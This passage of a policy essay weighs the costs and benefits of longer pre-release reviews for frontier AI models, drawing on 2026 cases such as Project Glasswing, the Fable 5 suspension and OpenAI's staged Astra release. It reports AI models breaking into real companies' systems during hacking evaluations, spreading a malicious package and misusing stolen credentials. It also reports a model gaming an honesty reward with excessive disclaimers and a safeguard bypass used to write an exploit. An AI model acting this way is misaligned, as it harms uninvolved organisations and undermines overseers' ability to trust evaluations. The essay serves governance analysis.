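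A delay may also achieve less if less careful companies catch up. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many competitors to have models as good at hacking as its Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. On that forecast, a one-month delay uses up between a twelfth and a sixth of the lead. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If a law made developers wait equally long, each would lose less to its rivals, although companies not subject to the law could still gain.

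A longer review also delays defenders' access to a model that could help them find and fix security flaws. About 50 organisations got Mythos Preview in April 2026 under a programme called Project Glasswing. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That is over 200 a day on average. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

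But finding a flaw helps only if somebody repairs it. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain open-source software, many of them volunteers, and they had patched only 75. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic pointed out that most of the usual 90-day repair period remained. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised the company for withholding details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right about that, defenders lose little by waiting, because they can use the other models. However, Mozilla's results and AISI's tests suggest that Mythos Preview was an improvement, at least over earlier Claude models.

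An extra month's wait therefore probably hurts companies that can repair their own software quickly more than it hurts volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle. The delay also keeps the new model away from attackers, but that helps less if they have a good alternative. Some security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits on its tools for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models without guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

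### When testing causes the harm

Testing can hurt people who have nothing to do with the review. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises run on the evaluator Irregular's systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

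*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which models attacked real systems during evaluations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

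The two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed.

Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search, about one in 23,500, were involved in the three break-ins. At that rate, another 10,000 runs would have roughly a 35% chance of including at least one more like these six. The estimate is crude because four of the six were repeats of the same exercise. The danger also depends much more on whether the test environment is sealed than on how long the review lasts, since a badly sealed test can do damage on its first day.

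Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon resumed internal ones, but outside testing of unreleased models stayed on hold for "several weeks", according to a Reuters report at the end of August, when that testing resumed. An outside team whose 30-day window opened on 23 July could have lost most of that time.

The new precautions also take time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to let the model try to escape from the test environment, under close supervision, before the real tests begin. It also asks them to check that each challenge has a solution, because a model given an impossible task may look for a solution elsewhere. Evaluators can check the challenges before they get the new model, but they need the model for the escape attempt, so that step has to fit into the access window.

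Anthropic at first blamed mainly a failure of the test setup. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing strong evidence that the internet was real. Its own checks before release had shown no sign of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so another month of the old tests would probably have missed the problem too.

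### Danger before release

A model can also do harm before it is released. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) describes three ways this could happen: thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy; employees could misuse the model; or the model could pursue aims of its own while the company uses it. A review just before release does little to prevent any of these, because by then the company may have been storing and using the model for months.

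The events of 2026 support this argument. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during the kind of evaluation it runs before release. OpenAI wrote in August that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as models become more capable.

It's less clear that a longer wait makes these dangers worse. Releasing a model doesn't end them, since the company still has the weights and its staff still use the model. But a delay lengthens the time when only the company has the model and outsiders may not know what it can do. METR worried about this secrecy because people can't prepare for an ability they haven't heard of, or object to the risk.

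Extending a review from 30 days to 90 may add little protection against theft or internal misuse. A regulator could ask for better security and monitoring during the wait, but these would be just as useful without the extra 60 days. But METR considered testing before release probably necessary to protect against misuse by outsiders.

Reviewers could save time by starting during training, before employees use the model widely. METR has recommended this kind of early testing. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed during training that Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits and lost three days of training. If staff had found the problem a week before launch, they might have had to repeat much more of the work.

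Anthropic's own employees caught this. Outside reviewers would need to be there at the right moment to do the same, which continuous assessment would make possible. Someone would still have to check the final version, but that check can be shorter if reviewers have already built their tests and learned how the model behaves. Most of the review would then add no delay to the release.

### One long review or several stages?

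A developer can also release the model in stages, first to a few selected users and later to more. Some people then benefit earlier than they would under one long review, so the delay does less harm. A staged release can also show how the model performs in real work. Early users may misuse the model or let it leak, so the developer has to choose them carefully.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare, as Willison (2026) explained that day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. During this first stage of the release, Anthropic and its partners learned that fixing flaws had become much slower than finding them. Laboratory testers could have counted the flaws, but they probably would not have learned how many reports volunteers could handle.

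On 2 June Anthropic began a second stage by inviting about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. It wrote that day that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards. The company had doubled the number of people working on those safeguards in the month before the launch, so the safeguards may well have been ready by then. But a week was too short for Anthropic to learn much from the new partners, and outsiders can't tell what result would have made it delay the release.

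The partners were also the wrong people to test the public safeguards, because Anthropic had vetted them and they had good reasons to use the model for defence. A limited release like this reveals little about how well the filters will work once millions of strangers can try to get around them.

OpenAI divided Astra's release by ability as well as by user. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking skills. Other users would get access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company expected its safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work at first and planned to adjust them later. Dividing the release this way meant that most customers did not have to wait for OpenAI to decide whom to trust with the most dangerous skills.

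OpenAI has published little about what it learned from the testers. On 5 November, it gave GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, to selected customers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of one set of hacking tasks, while Astra refused all of them even with Daybreak Blue access. So two months after Astra's launch, many defenders still lacked some of the abilities they might want. The industrial security company Dragos also tested GPT-6 Cyber in a mock power plant, where the model found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in software for managing protective equipment. OpenAI refined its safeguards afterwards.

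### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

The case for releasing a model in stages, or after a shorter review, is stronger if the developer can withdraw it later. Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a withdrawal can happen and how much trouble it can cause.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. The US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had used it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

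At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before letting any foreigner use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison had a program sending Fable 5 a message about once a minute. The program got its last answer just before 9:58 that evening, more than four and a half hours after the order, and an error message a minute later.

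Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. Users got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Mythos 5 returned only to a limited set of American organisations at first.

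If a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can withdraw it within hours and repair its safeguards within weeks. This limits the harm from a flaw that reviewers miss, so each extra day of review before release is somewhat less valuable. But withdrawal can't undo an attack that has already happened, and it depends on somebody reporting the flaw. Unlike Amazon's researchers, a criminal would have had a reason to keep the method secret.

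The suspension may also have been out of proportion to the danger. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The government has not published its full reasoning, but if Anthropic is right, customers around the world lost the model for 18 days over something older models could already do. Anthropic has proposed scoring such weaknesses by how much new ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they work for, and how easy they are to use and discover. An agreed scale might have allowed a quick repair without a shutdown.

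An extra 18 days of review before launch would have kept the model from users for about as long as the suspension did, without interrupting work they had already started. But reviewers might still have missed this bypass, and Anthropic thinks no model can fully resist such tricks. A regulator that postponed every launch until reviewers could find no bypass would probably never allow a launch.

If Fable 5's weights had been public, neither the order nor the repair would have worked. The classifier runs on Anthropic's computers and checks requests before they reach the model. Someone with a downloaded copy can leave out the classifier and train the model not to refuse. Suppose a flaw does the same harm every day that people can exploit it. Finding it before release prevents three days of harm if the developer would have withdrawn the model after three days, but 365 days of harm, about 120 times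 as much, if people would have kept using a downloaded copy for a year. The real ratio could be lower, since people move on to newer models, but the difference justifies a much longer review for models with public weights.

A developer could still offer the model through its own service for some months and fix the problems users find before it publishes the weights. Publishing the weights can't be undone, so that stage should have the most demanding check.

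### Longer reviews for riskier models

A small update should usually get a much shorter review than a large advance. Suppose an update adds three new flaws, one easy to find, one hard and one very hard, and all flaws are equally harmful. If each day of delay does 7% as much harm as finding one flaw prevents, reviewers should stop after five days. If delay is just as harmful for the model with 30 flaws, they should review it for 56 days.

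Under the executive order of June 2026, the US government asks for up to 30 days with a model only if it passes a classified threshold for hacking ability, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the NSA sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that no outsider can catch a mistake, and suggests that independent research centres already working for the government take part in the assessment. In its post on Fable 5, Anthropic separately promised the government early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security.

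Deciding which models need a long review also requires some quick tests, like those in the EU Code. Reviewers should compare the new model with the last one that had a full review, not just with the previous version. Ten updates that each raise a score by 5% raise it by 63% in total, even though no single update looks important.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking, for example, triggers more work. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI slowed Astra's release and also kept a large training run on hold until new security requirements were in place, restarting it on 28 August. The length of the hold depended on meeting those requirements rather than on a set date, although OpenAI itself decided when it had met them.

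An open-ended review needs someone other than the developer to decide when it ends, or the company can declare the work finished when a competitor launches. It also needs regular dates on which reviewers explain what they still don't know and how they plan to find out. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents runs for eight weeks, but both sides can extend it, and Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. Extending an investigation of past events does the company little harm. The same promise would be much harder to keep before a launch, when each week of delay would do more harm.
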